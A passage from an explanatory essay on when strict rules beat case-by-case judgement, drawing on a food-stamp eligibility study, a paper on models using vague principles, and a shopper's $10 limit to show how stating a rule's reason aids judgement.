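DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict rules may be better when exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. Their own food-stamp scenario may be such a case. Families over the limit may have to wait up to 45 days for benefits. If a counsellor makes an exception for a family one dollar over the limit, that family avoids the wait, but another family with the same income may meet a stricter counsellor and have to wait. A model trained on the participants' answers would tend to make the same exception. The researchers add that professionals might follow policies more closely than the ordinary people in their study, so matching those people more closely is not always an improvement.

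The case for judgement is strongest when delay does harm and nobody foresaw the situation. A driver who waits at an empty junction while someone lies unconscious on the pavement gains nothing from the rule's predictability. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that language models can use even a principle as vague as "good for humanity", which seems almost meaningless, to make more helpful and safer decisions. But when a principle is vague, others can't easily check whether a particular decision complied with it.

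Whoever sets a rule can make judgement easier by giving the reason for it. A shopper who knows only the $10 limit has to guess whether one cent matters. If the friend says that the limit is there to avoid overpriced brands, the shopper can buy the flour for $10.01, but should leave it on the shelf if the reason is that $10 is all the money there is.
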